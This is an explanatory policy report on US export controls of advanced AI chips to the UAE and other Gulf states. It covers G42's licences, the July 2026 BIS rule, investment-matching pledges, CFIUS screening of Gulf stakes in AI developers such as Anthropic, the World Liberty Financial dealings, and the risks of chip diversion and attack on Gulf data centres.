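Before Trump's trip, American officials had at one point planned to approve only about 100,000 chips a year for the whole country. The Star reported that some of them thought Washington got too little in return for the increase, especially on China, and that the security conditions lacked detail. PC Gamer quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying in June that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data centre and the cloud service connected to it. That condition seemed to rule out G42 running its own chips.

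### The licences of late 2025

The first licences came in October 2025 and covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, but none for G42. A US official told Bloomberg that approval followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a similar amount in the United States. According to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, the licences let American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, use the chips in the UAE, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions". *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (Combs, 2025) reports that in early November Microsoft disclosed licences for the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older and much weaker chip.

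On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised the two Gulf companies themselves, G42 and Humain, to buy chips. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year reportedly planned for G42, and less than 6% of the 600,000 chips in Humain's plan with Nvidia.

G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department didn't describe. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was still "engaging" with them about the details that day. G42 (2025) announced that its chips would operate under the Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system approved under BIS guidelines. Even Soliman, who supports the exports, urged the department to publish the requirements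 so that other buyers would know what to build.

Chip deliveries were slow. Only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026, according to Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). They attribute the delays to infighting in Washington, concern about China and American pressure on the UAE to keep its investment promises.

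In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system called the common operating picture, which is meant to show American officials in real time who is using G42's chips. Helberg called the arrangement voluntary. The UAE Embassy says the system cryptographically tracks every job on the cluster, but also calls it a pilot. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee object that the arrangement lets G42 help write the standards Washington will use to judge the company.

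### What changed in July 2026

BIS set out the current terms in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. The rule removed the UAE from Country Group D:4 and from D:3, a group for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and added it to A:5, a favoured group that includes America's traditional allies in Europe and Asia.

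For most goods, the new group brings easier terms for the whole country, but AI chips are an exception. BIS still requires a licence for them unless the recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities in the regulations.

The last column of the table covers License Exception STA, a separate benefit that lets approved recipients obtain some military, satellite and other sensitive goods without a licence.

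| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | License Exception STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No |
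| State-owned corporations and all other companies | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them |

State-owned corporations don't count as government agencies, so the approval for the Emirati government doesn't extend to its oil company or its investment funds. MGX gets better treatment than they do, but officials still have to approve each application.

G42, OpenAI and Oracle, the three companies with main roles in running or using Stargate UAE, are all on the July list. If they are the only end users, the project no longer needs chip licences. Anthropic was not on the list, although MGX owns shares in the company.

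The rule sets no limit on quantity. An approved entity could import 500,000 or more chips a year without asking BIS for permission, as long as it obeyed the general bans on certain users and uses. BIS expects only about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods affected, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. He doesn't have to consult the Defense Department under the rule. BIS will consider American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record. According to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026), the rule does not specify what evidence applicants should provide.

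### Does G42 have to become American?

G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 April, but the rule's explanation and legal text both give 6 April.

In its explanation, BIS says the companies can stay on the list by becoming "U.S. companies" by the deadline or by applying again through the 30-day process. Under the stricter legal text, the approval expires automatically unless BIS announces otherwise, even for a company that has become American. G42 would therefore be wise to get a notice from BIS even if it changed its ownership in time.

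BIS doesn't define "US company." Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes the phrase to mean a company with its headquarters in the United States. Emirati officials have reportedly gone further and promised that American investors would own most of G42. G42 could meet the headquarters definition by moving to Texas while still belonging to Abu Dhabi, and it could meet the ownership promise by selling Americans 51% of its shares while leaving the same people in charge.

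The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). According to AGBI, Bloomberg reported in September that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars from outside investors, and two days later reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment, according to TNW. It already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and Silver Lake, but their stakes are too small to make it an American company.

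Completing a majority sale by April would be hard. The two sides would have to value a company whose worth depends on continued access to chips, and that access depends on the sale. G42 also appears to own half of the company that manages MGX. If G42 kept that stake, buyers of 51% of G42 would indirectly own about a quarter of MGX's manager, which Abu Dhabi may not want. A new application, or an extension from BIS while talks continue, seems more likely. To be sure of an answer by the deadline, G42 would have to apply by about the start of March.

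If G42 missed the deadline, it could keep its chips but would need licences for new ones, a requirement that would matter more as the old chips aged. OpenAI and Oracle could still import chips for the campus, because their approval has no expiry date. G42 might then become mainly a landlord for equipment owned by American companies.

### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait

The July rule did not benefit the other Gulf states. Saudi Arabia signed a strategic AI partnership with the United States in November 2025 that includes supplies of advanced chips, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). But Humain still needs a licence for the chips.

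Humain would need further approvals to complete both its first order of 18,000 chips and its planned expansion of about 27,000. Together they total about 45,000 chips, but the November 2025 authorisation covers only 35,000, and the newer chips in the expansion may each count as more than one GB300. Aramco's purchase of 49% of Humain doesn't bring it closer to G42's terms, since the company remains entirely Saudi-owned.

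Qatar would reportedly be allowed 300,000 chips through 2028, though this is unconfirmed. The UAE's reported allowance is far larger, at 500,000 a year. Qai would get a third of Qatar's chips, compared with the fifth of the UAE's meant for G42. Kuwait faces the same licence requirement but has no national AI company trying to buy on this scale.

Leber and her co-authors expect Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and doubt that Washington can keep refusing them. But the UAE's terms are awkward to apply to other countries. BIS justified them partly by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its status as a Major Defense Partner, and gave G42 only nine months.

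### How does matching investment work?

According to the White House, the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, which is a commitment to match capacity. In October 2025, however, Bloomberg reported that the UAE would match the value of its chip shipments dollar for dollar. Xiao has promised that G42 will match in the United States whatever it builds at home, but has not said how the match would be measured.

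These versions imply very different costs. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, of which about $26 billion is for computing hardware.

| Way of counting | Emirati money needed in the US to match 1 GW at home |
|---|---|
| The value of the hardware, dollar for dollar | About $26bn |
| An equal new campus with chips and no borrowing | About $38bn |
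| An equal new campus without chips, with 70% debt | About $4bn |
| A stake in a company that already owns 1 GW | Depends on the size of the stake; may add no capacity |

The last method would be by far the easiest. The UAE might already have matched the 5 GW planned at home if it could count all of Aligned's 6.4 GW, including unbuilt sites and those outside the United States. It would have much further to go if only MGX's share of new American capacity counted.

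The word "finance" allows an even smaller contribution, because a fund that lends a small part of a campus's cost has helped to finance it. "As powerful" is also hard to apply to a landlord like Aligned, which doesn't usually own the chips in its buildings.

Matching dollars would be simpler to audit, but the required investment would depend on whose chips count. Epoch AI's hardware costs and Soliman's chip count together imply about $52,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network. At that price, matching the full quota of 500,000 chips would require about $26 billion of investment a year. That is about 70% of the $37 billion or so that Abu Dhabi's three big funds and MGX together could plausibly invest in the United States each year across all industries. If the UAE had to match only the fifth of the chips allotted to G42, it would have to invest about $5 billion a year.

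Officials on both sides seem to count Emirati investment generously. When Washington authorised the chips in November 2025, the UAE's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) listed investments in energy, chip factories and critical minerals alongside data centres. BIS was even more generous in July, when it valued the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023. Direct investment normally means stakes large enough to give the owner a say in the business, and the UAE can't have bought almost $1 trillion of them in three years. BIS probably included smaller shareholdings and bonds, or investments that the UAE has only promised.

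The May 2025 framework contains no formula for matching and no penalty for falling short. The known enforcement came through licences. In October 2025, Bloomberg's sources expected the timing of further approvals to depend partly on how Emirati investment plans developed. That gave the UAE a reason to produce actual projects, even if there was no agreed way to count them.

The July rule removed most of this pressure. It doesn't mention matching, and the government agencies and American companies on the list no longer need licences that officials could hold back. Washington can still raise the subject when G42's approval comes up in April or when MGX applies for chips. In July the UAE's foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said the country was ahead of schedule on its wider $1.4 trillion pledge, according to TNW.

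### Did Washington get enough?

Supporters of the exports want the world's AI to run on American technology. Soliman argues that the United States is in a long contest with China over total computing capacity, and that Gulf partners let American companies expand faster and serve customers in Asia and Africa. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed in October 2025 that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East".

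Evidence from 2025 suggests that China was not yet ready to replace the United States as a supplier of chips to the Gulf. Huawei was offering Gulf customers a few thousand older-generation chips, with little success. Some Trump officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei had little capacity to compete. Lawfare's article argued that China's shortage of good chips let Washington ask the Gulf for more. It suggested asking the UAE and Saudi Arabia to limit their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies, or to replace Chinese cloud services in government. At the time, Abu Dhabi's main platform for public services ran on Tencent's cloud, and an Aramco venture fund had joined a $400 million investment in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu.

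A better argument for the exports is that the Gulf has money and energy, while American developers are short of power and some are short of capital. In a comment quoted by the UAE Embassy, Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, doubts that the United States can win the AI race without partners who have both capital and energy. The war has weakened this argument too. Leber and her co-authors calculate that a six-month delay, slightly higher construction costs and modest insurance costs would probably make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States.

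Their main objection is about security. Before July, BIS could attach conditions to each licence, such as limits on remote access by Chinese users, and could refuse a buyer's next licence if the buyer broke them. Licence-free shipments have no such conditions. They think Washington gave up this leverage without getting any visible new security promise or any concession on the UAE's relations with China and Russia. They also worry about theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, now that American officials have less authority over the data centres that may hold them.

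The UAE argues that it had already made concessions in return for chips. It points to the removal of Huawei equipment, the agreement behind Microsoft's investment and the common operating picture. In January 2026 it also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries working on secure technology supplies. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties with China. BIS cites the UAE's own export controls and an American export control officer stationed in the country.

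The UAE made real concessions before July, but the rule itself seems to have brought Washington few new ones. The main question now is whether the earlier concessions will last without licences to back them. Microsoft's agreement is binding, but its terms are mostly private. The monitoring system could be more useful than periodic reports if it works as the embassy describes, but G42 offered it voluntarily while it needed Washington's approval.

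Another defence of the rule is that the UAE earned it. BIS credits the country with a key role during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and Iran fired on the UAE while it was hosting American troops. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. Rewarding an ally may encourage others to help, but it doesn't oblige the UAE to do anything about chips. Critics also suspect a financial motive, because a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency business. Helberg has denied that this influenced chip policy.

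Washington has kept some of its leverage. BIS wrote the July rule without asking for public comment, put it into effect four days before formal publication, and could reverse it just as fast. American companies are supposed to own most of the chips in the UAE, and they must obey American law wherever they operate. G42 also has to keep buying newer chips to stay competitive.

But reversing the rule would do Washington more harm than refusing a licence. It would be a public break with a wartime partner that invests heavily in American AI companies, and it could strand equipment belonging to OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. Washington can quietly refuse or delay a single licence. If Washington lets the approval lapse, it could put that kind of pressure on G42 again after April 2027.

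## How is Gulf investment in US AI companies screened, and what influence does it bring?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) screens foreign investment, separately from the export controls on chips. The Treasury chairs the committee, which also includes the Defense, Commerce and State departments. CFIUS can clear an investment, attach conditions to it or ask the president to block it. But it has authority over only some investments, and most Gulf stakes in AI developers are probably not among them.

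### How CFIUS reviews an investment

CFIUS first has to establish that it may review the deal. It can review any purchase that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as closing a factory or replacing senior managers, and it doesn't begin at a fixed percentage of the votes. An investor with 20% of the votes might have control if the other shareholders all had small stakes, but not if a founder held the rest.

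Since Congress widened its powers in 2018, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A leading AI developer would probably qualify, since it holds data on millions of people and may work with export-controlled technology. Even then, a small stake counts only if the investor also gets at least one of these rights:

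- a seat on the board, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- access to technical information that isn't public
- a say in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

A board seat, an observer seat or access to technical information could each be useful to a foreign government. A director votes on the company's plans, and an observer usually reads the same papers but can't vote. Someone with technical access could pass on a chip design or a training method. Financial results don't count as technical information, so an investor can see a developer's accounts without bringing the deal under review.

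The investor and the company can then usually choose whether to file, but they must file when an investor that is at least 49% state-owned buys 25% or more of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, a quarter of the company would have cost about $240 billion, nearly five times the size of MGX's fund. Filing is also compulsory for some investments in companies whose technology would need an export licence to reach the investor's country. The July 2026 export rule may have reduced these filings for Emirati investors, because fewer goods now need a licence.

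A full filing starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation. If the case goes to the president, he has another 15 days to decide. In simpler cases, investors can file a short declaration and get a response within 30 days.

Investors often file with CFIUS even when they don't have to, because it can open a case after a deal has closed. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had made Prosperity7, an Aramco venture fund, sell its shares in Rain AI, an American chip start-up that OpenAI's Sam Altman had also backed.

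CFIUS can also approve a deal subject to a mitigation agreement, a binding contract with the companies involved. The agreement can bar the investor from technical information, require American citizens as directors or security officers, keep data in the United States and make the companies pay for outside auditors. Breaking it can lead to a fine as large as the deal's value.

A fund that buys 2% of an AI developer and receives only financial reports therefore needs no clearance. A foreign state that invests through a fund with an American manager normally doesn't need clearance either, as long as the state gets neither control nor technical information. Kuwait's investment in AIP may fall into this category.

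The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, so it isn't clear whether the committee reviewed MGX's stakes in AI developers or the purchase of Aligned. A review of the Aligned deal would be less surprising, because MGX and its partners bought the whole company.

### A faster route for known investors

In February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, which called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and easier treatment for investors from allied countries. According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), those investors would benefit if they "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries". The policy also welcomed passive investment from any country, including shares without votes, board seats or access to technology, and therefore left the exemption for small stakes in place.

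The Treasury announced a fast track for foreign investors in May 2025 and invited several frequent filers to comment on a pilot, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program and Requests Public Input* (2026). Under the proposed fast track, called the Known Investor Program, an investor would give CFIUS detailed information about itself before it had a deal to file. CFIUS could then concentrate on the deal when the filing arrived. The Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026. In September, Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) reported that the full programme should begin in 2027.

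Under the proposed Known Investor Program, CFIUS would look at an investor's record with the committee and its ties to sanctioned parties and adversary countries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The proposal has no list of eligible countries. Investors would have to disclose their partners and business in adversary countries, any foreign government subsidies or contracts, and where they buy hardware and software, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program*. The law firm Pillsbury expects frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk to benefit most.

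These disclosures could be awkward for Gulf investors. When G42 gave up its shares in ByteDance, they went to another firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, and an Aramco venture fund has invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu. CFIUS might find few Chinese ties if it looked at MGX alone, but it would find more if it also counted other companies under the same chairman. The Treasury stressed in its request for comments (Federal Register, 2026) that joining the programme would not guarantee any particular outcome.

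Even a Gulf fund that qualified for the fast track would gain little from it when buying a small stake in an AI developer, because such purchases often need no review. The fast track would help more with deals like the purchase of Aligned, where the investors take control.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

A company can refuse investors whom the law would allow. Anthropic refused investment from at least one Gulf state in 2024, then changed its approach in 2025.

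#### The sale of FTX's shares

By March 2024, the administrators of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX were looking for buyers for its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic, which it had bought for $500 million in 2021. Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors, and its executives cited national security, according to anonymous sources in a CNBC report summarised in The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*.

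Abu Dhabi faced no such ban. According to court documents cited in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold 29.5 million Anthropic shares to 24 buyers. More than half went to ATIC Third International Investment, a Mubadala company, which paid $500 million for roughly 3% of Anthropic. The next-largest buyer named, the trading firm Jane Street, paid $100 million. The money went to FTX's estate rather than to Anthropic.

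National security alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic treated Saudi Arabia and the UAE differently. Both are monarchies whose rulers control the main funds, and G42, in which Mubadala is a shareholder, had promised to stop buying from Huawei only three months earlier. Reputation may have mattered too, since the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 still made Saudi money controversial. CNBC described the shares as non-voting, which would have made any buyer less concerning.

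The FTX shares may have been the start of MGX's large gain on Anthropic. If later share sales halved the 3% stake, it would have been worth about $24 billion after Anthropic's first week on the stock market, not far from the $20 billion gain that MGX reported. Mubadala, which co-founded MGX, could have transferred the shares to it, but this is a guess.

#### Dario Amodei's memo

In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*).

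Amodei accepted that the decision would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him calling the rule that no bad person should benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He wanted the investments to be "purely financial", so that investors would gain no leverage. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East in the text WIRED published, because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain military dominance.

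He also doubted that this limit would hold. An investor who is expected to join future rounds has some "soft power", he wrote, and the largest sums might be hard to raise without agreeing to more than a sale of shares. He blamed competition for the decision, arguing that rivals had already moved closer to Gulf governments and that, without a rule for the whole industry, Anthropic would fall behind if it alone held back.

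The memo was hard to reconcile with Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since shareholders without voting rights have little power to set those terms. But Amodei knew that people might see the change as hypocritical.

Qatar's fund invested two months after the memo, and both it and MGX invested more in 2026. In June, The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) asked how Anthropic could want to keep AI away from repressive regimes while Abu Dhabi was one of its owners.

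### What influence do the shares bring?

#### Votes

Anthropic's listing documents give outside shareholders almost no formal power. The table combines terms from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Share class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
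|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
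| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust has up to five members, none with a financial interest in Anthropic. It chooses most of the directors, and the founders' share normally decides who gets the remaining seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders and the trust can together elect every director.

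If MGX owns about 1.3% of Anthropic and all its shares are Class A, it has roughly 1% of the general vote. Its vote would matter more if the founders couldn't agree, because their share of the vote would then be divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders lose that share if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. Even then, MGX would have only about 2% of the general vote, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

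Any special rights that MGX or QIA negotiated as private investors would normally have ended with the listing. OpenAI and SpaceX have no known Gulf directors. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Elon Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX. Gulf investors have much more formal power in data-centre companies. As owners of Aligned, MGX and its partners can choose its directors and decide where it builds.

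#### Information

A large investor in a private company usually receives financial reports and can question the managers. MGX owns shares in three competing developers, so it might learn how much each one spends on computing or earns from its customers. It could use that knowledge when negotiating rent for a data centre or deciding which company to back next.

No public evidence shows that a Gulf shareholder received model weights, training methods or other technical secrets from a developer, or that MGX passed one developer's information to another. This is only mildly reassuring, because investment contracts are private and a leak might never become public.

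Anthropic's listing has reduced its shareholders' information advantage, because the company now has to publish its results to everyone. A Gulf company that hosts a developer's computers may be able to learn things that a shareholder can't, but that access comes from running the site rather than from investing.

#### The next round

Amodei's warning about soft power is the best evidence that a company's dependence on future funding can give investors influence over it. He knew Anthropic's finances and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness to his own staff. But he was describing a risk, and no known decision at Anthropic shows that a Gulf investor used this kind of pressure.

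Anthropic's need for Gulf money has also fallen since then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before the listing brought in more. According to Anthropic, Amazon alone supplied $5 billion in May, far more than MGX was reportedly considering in February. The cloud companies that also supply Anthropic's computing are more likely to have this kind of leverage than MGX or QIA, if any investors do.

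Anthropic will probably still need more capital, since Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. But a listed company can sell shares to thousands of investors, so losing one of them matters less.

Soft power is more plausible at OpenAI, which is losing a lot of money and may soon raise more from Gulf funds. Even without an explicit demand, OpenAI has reason to avoid offending Abu Dhabi, its investor, landlord and customer.

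#### Where to build

Humain has said publicly that it will fund only companies that bring computing or jobs to Saudi Arabia. No similar condition is publicly known for MGX's or QIA's investments in AI developers.

MGX first invested in OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI joined the Abu Dhabi campus project in May 2025. The investment may have helped bring about the campus, but OpenAI also wanted more electricity and customers in the region, and the US government supported the project. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether MGX asked for anything in return.

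Anthropic has no known campus in the Gulf, so it seems to have kept to the limit Amodei set in his memo so far. The limit would be harder to keep if power for new American data centres ran short and Abu Dhabi offered Anthropic a finished building.

### Binance, World Liberty and the chip agreements

Critics have focused more on payments involving the president's family than on shares in AI developers. Members of the Trump and Witkoff families helped found World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024. Steve Witkoff is the president's Middle East envoy, and his son Zach helps run the company.

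World Liberty issues a stablecoin called USD1, a digital token that its holder can exchange for one dollar. The dollars behind the tokens go into safe assets such as short-term US government debt, and World Liberty earns the interest. MGX used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance. At an interest rate of 4%, the reserves behind that payment would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use, though World Liberty owed the $2 billion itself to whoever held the tokens.

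The Wall Street Journal later reported a more direct payment. Aryam Investment 1, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Half was due upfront, including $187 million for Trump family companies and at least $31 million for companies linked to the Witkoffs. Two G42 executives joined World Liberty's five-member board.

| Date | Crypto dealings | Chip policy |
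|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty, four days before Trump takes office | – |
| 12 March 2025 | MGX and Binance announce the $2 billion investment | – |
| 1 May 2025 | Zach Witkoff announces that MGX will pay in USD1 | – |
| 15 May 2025 | – | The US and the UAE announce the AI campus and framework |
| 19 November 2025 | – | Washington authorises chips for G42 and Humain |
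| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals Aryam's purchase | – |
| 10 July 2026 | – | The rule allowing some chip exports without a licence takes effect |

In May 2025 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and Senator Jeff Merkley asked the Office of Government Ethics to investigate the USD1 payment. After the Journal's report, Warren called on the administration to reverse the chip approvals and on senior officials, including Steve Witkoff, to testify. In February 2026 she and Senator Andy Kim asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether CFIUS should review Aryam's stake.

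That question is reasonable under CFIUS's own criteria. Aryam's 49% stake in World Liberty, with two of five board seats, could bring considerable influence, much more than MGX's stake in Anthropic does. CFIUS's authority would depend partly on what data and technology World Liberty holds and on how Aryam's rights work in practice.

World Liberty confirmed Aryam's investment but denied that it was connected to chip policy. The company said neither the president nor Steve Witkoff was involved in the deal. Trump said he didn't know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

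Sheikh Tahnoon's company agreed to pay a business owned by the president's family before the president's administration approved chips for another of the sheikh's companies, but that sequence doesn't prove that one was given in exchange for the other. The New York Times investigated the USD1 and chip deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that either side explicitly offered one in return for the other. Proving an exchange would require more evidence, such as a message, a witness or a policy change that officials couldn't otherwise explain.

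There are other possible explanations. Nvidia wanted the sales, the UAE was promising large investments, and some officials thought that strict limits would help Chinese suppliers. On the day Washington authorised chips for G42, it gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance, although no Saudi purchase of World Liberty shares is known. This is evidence that the November licences were not simply given in return for a share purchase, but it is not very strong, because the Trump family also has property licensing deals in Saudi Arabia. The July rule favoured only the UAE, but by then the UAE had helped the United States in the war with Iran.

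A conflict of interest can exist even if a payment wasn't made in exchange for a government decision. Officials may act on what they expect the president would like, and a foreign government may believe that its payment helped even if it didn't. The federal criminal law on conflicts of interest doesn't apply to the president, so it doesn't force him to choose between his family's business and making decisions about the UAE.

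### Should AI developers take the money?

Part of the objection is that the investment enriches the UAE's rulers, who allow no political parties and have imprisoned dozens of government critics. If Anthropic succeeds, they will receive some of the profit and can spend it on surveillance or weapons as easily as on schools. Keeping the shares passive doesn't address this, because MGX's $20 billion gain is worth the same with or without voting rights.

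Vittori and Kumar (2024) warn in *Sovereign Wealth Funds* that funds without adequate transparency are vulnerable to corruption and other governance failures. A developer that accepts money from such a fund may not know whose interests the fund serves, particularly when its chairman is also the country's national security adviser.

Defenders of Gulf investment reply that a small shareholder has little control. The evidence supports this claim at Anthropic, where the founders and the trust have nearly all the formal power. The evidence is weaker for companies that badly need their next investment, and the argument hardly applies to data-centre companies that Gulf investors own outright.

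The other defence of taking Gulf money is that it would go to rivals if one developer refused it. In 2025 this was a strong argument for Anthropic. OpenAI and xAI were already taking Gulf money, and a developer that fell behind would have had less influence over how the industry handled safety. The argument has weakened now that Anthropic can raise tens of billions of dollars elsewhere. It would also justify taking money from almost any investor a competitor would accept.

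Anthropic now has less control over who owns its shares, because anyone allowed to trade on Nasdaq can buy them. It can still refuse private deals, board seats and technical access. But only the US government could ban Gulf shareholders, and its current policy is to welcome passive investors.

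## How safe are AI data centres in the Gulf from theft, diversion and attack?

Owning a small share of an AI developer gives a Gulf state little access to its technology, but hosting the developer's computers could give it much more. Those computers would also be within range of Iranian missiles. Of the major risks, only attack is publicly known to have caused heavy losses so far. Iranian strikes in 2026 disabled much of Amazon's cloud service in the UAE and Bahrain for months, and some customers permanently lost data. There is far less public evidence of anyone diverting chips from a Gulf data centre, renting them to Chinese developers against American wishes or stealing a model.

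### Could the chips end up in China?

Chips are easiest to divert before they reach a data centre. A trading company can order servers for one country and resell them in another, while the manufacturer sees only the original paperwork. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

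A Chinese company can also buy advanced chips through a foreign subsidiary. BIS has required a licence for such sales since 2023, wherever the subsidiary is. But after BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, it took a year to publish guidance confirming that the older requirement still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026) explains. In the meantime, Chinese AI companies may have obtained advanced chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026).

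Chips are much harder to remove unnoticed once they are running in a large campus. A rack of 72 GB300s weighs more than a tonne and is connected to liquid cooling pipes. The roughly 100,000 chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE would fill about 1,400 racks. An inspector could count those in a day or two and compare a sample of serial numbers with Nvidia's shipping records. Inspectors could also check electricity use, since each missing rack would cut the site's demand by about 140 kW at full load.

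Software can also check a chip's location without a site visit. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because the signal can't travel faster than light does in optical fibre, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 200 km of the server. The method fails if someone can copy the secret key that identifies the chip.

Counting chips still requires inspectors, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, described BIS in 2025 as understaffed and underfunded, though it gave no staffing figures. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would fill almost 7,000 racks. A small team could keep track of them in a few large halls, but it would struggle if the UAE spread its later data centres around the country to protect them from attack, or if dozens of smaller companies joined the list of approved entities.

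The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) gave data centre operators abroad a commercial reason to admit inspectors. It offered faster chip supplies to data centres that had passed a security review, provided their operators accepted inspections and reported regularly. Approved entities in the UAE can now get chips without making such commitments in a licence application.

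The Trump administration has repeatedly played down the danger of diversion from the Gulf. After the 2025 deals, officials said the contracts included "robust US security standards" and that American companies would own and operate most of the computing, CEPA reported. In November 2026 BIS named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It did not name the UAE, which it had moved to a favoured group four months earlier. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait already needed licences, so their absence from the list does not show that BIS trusts them.

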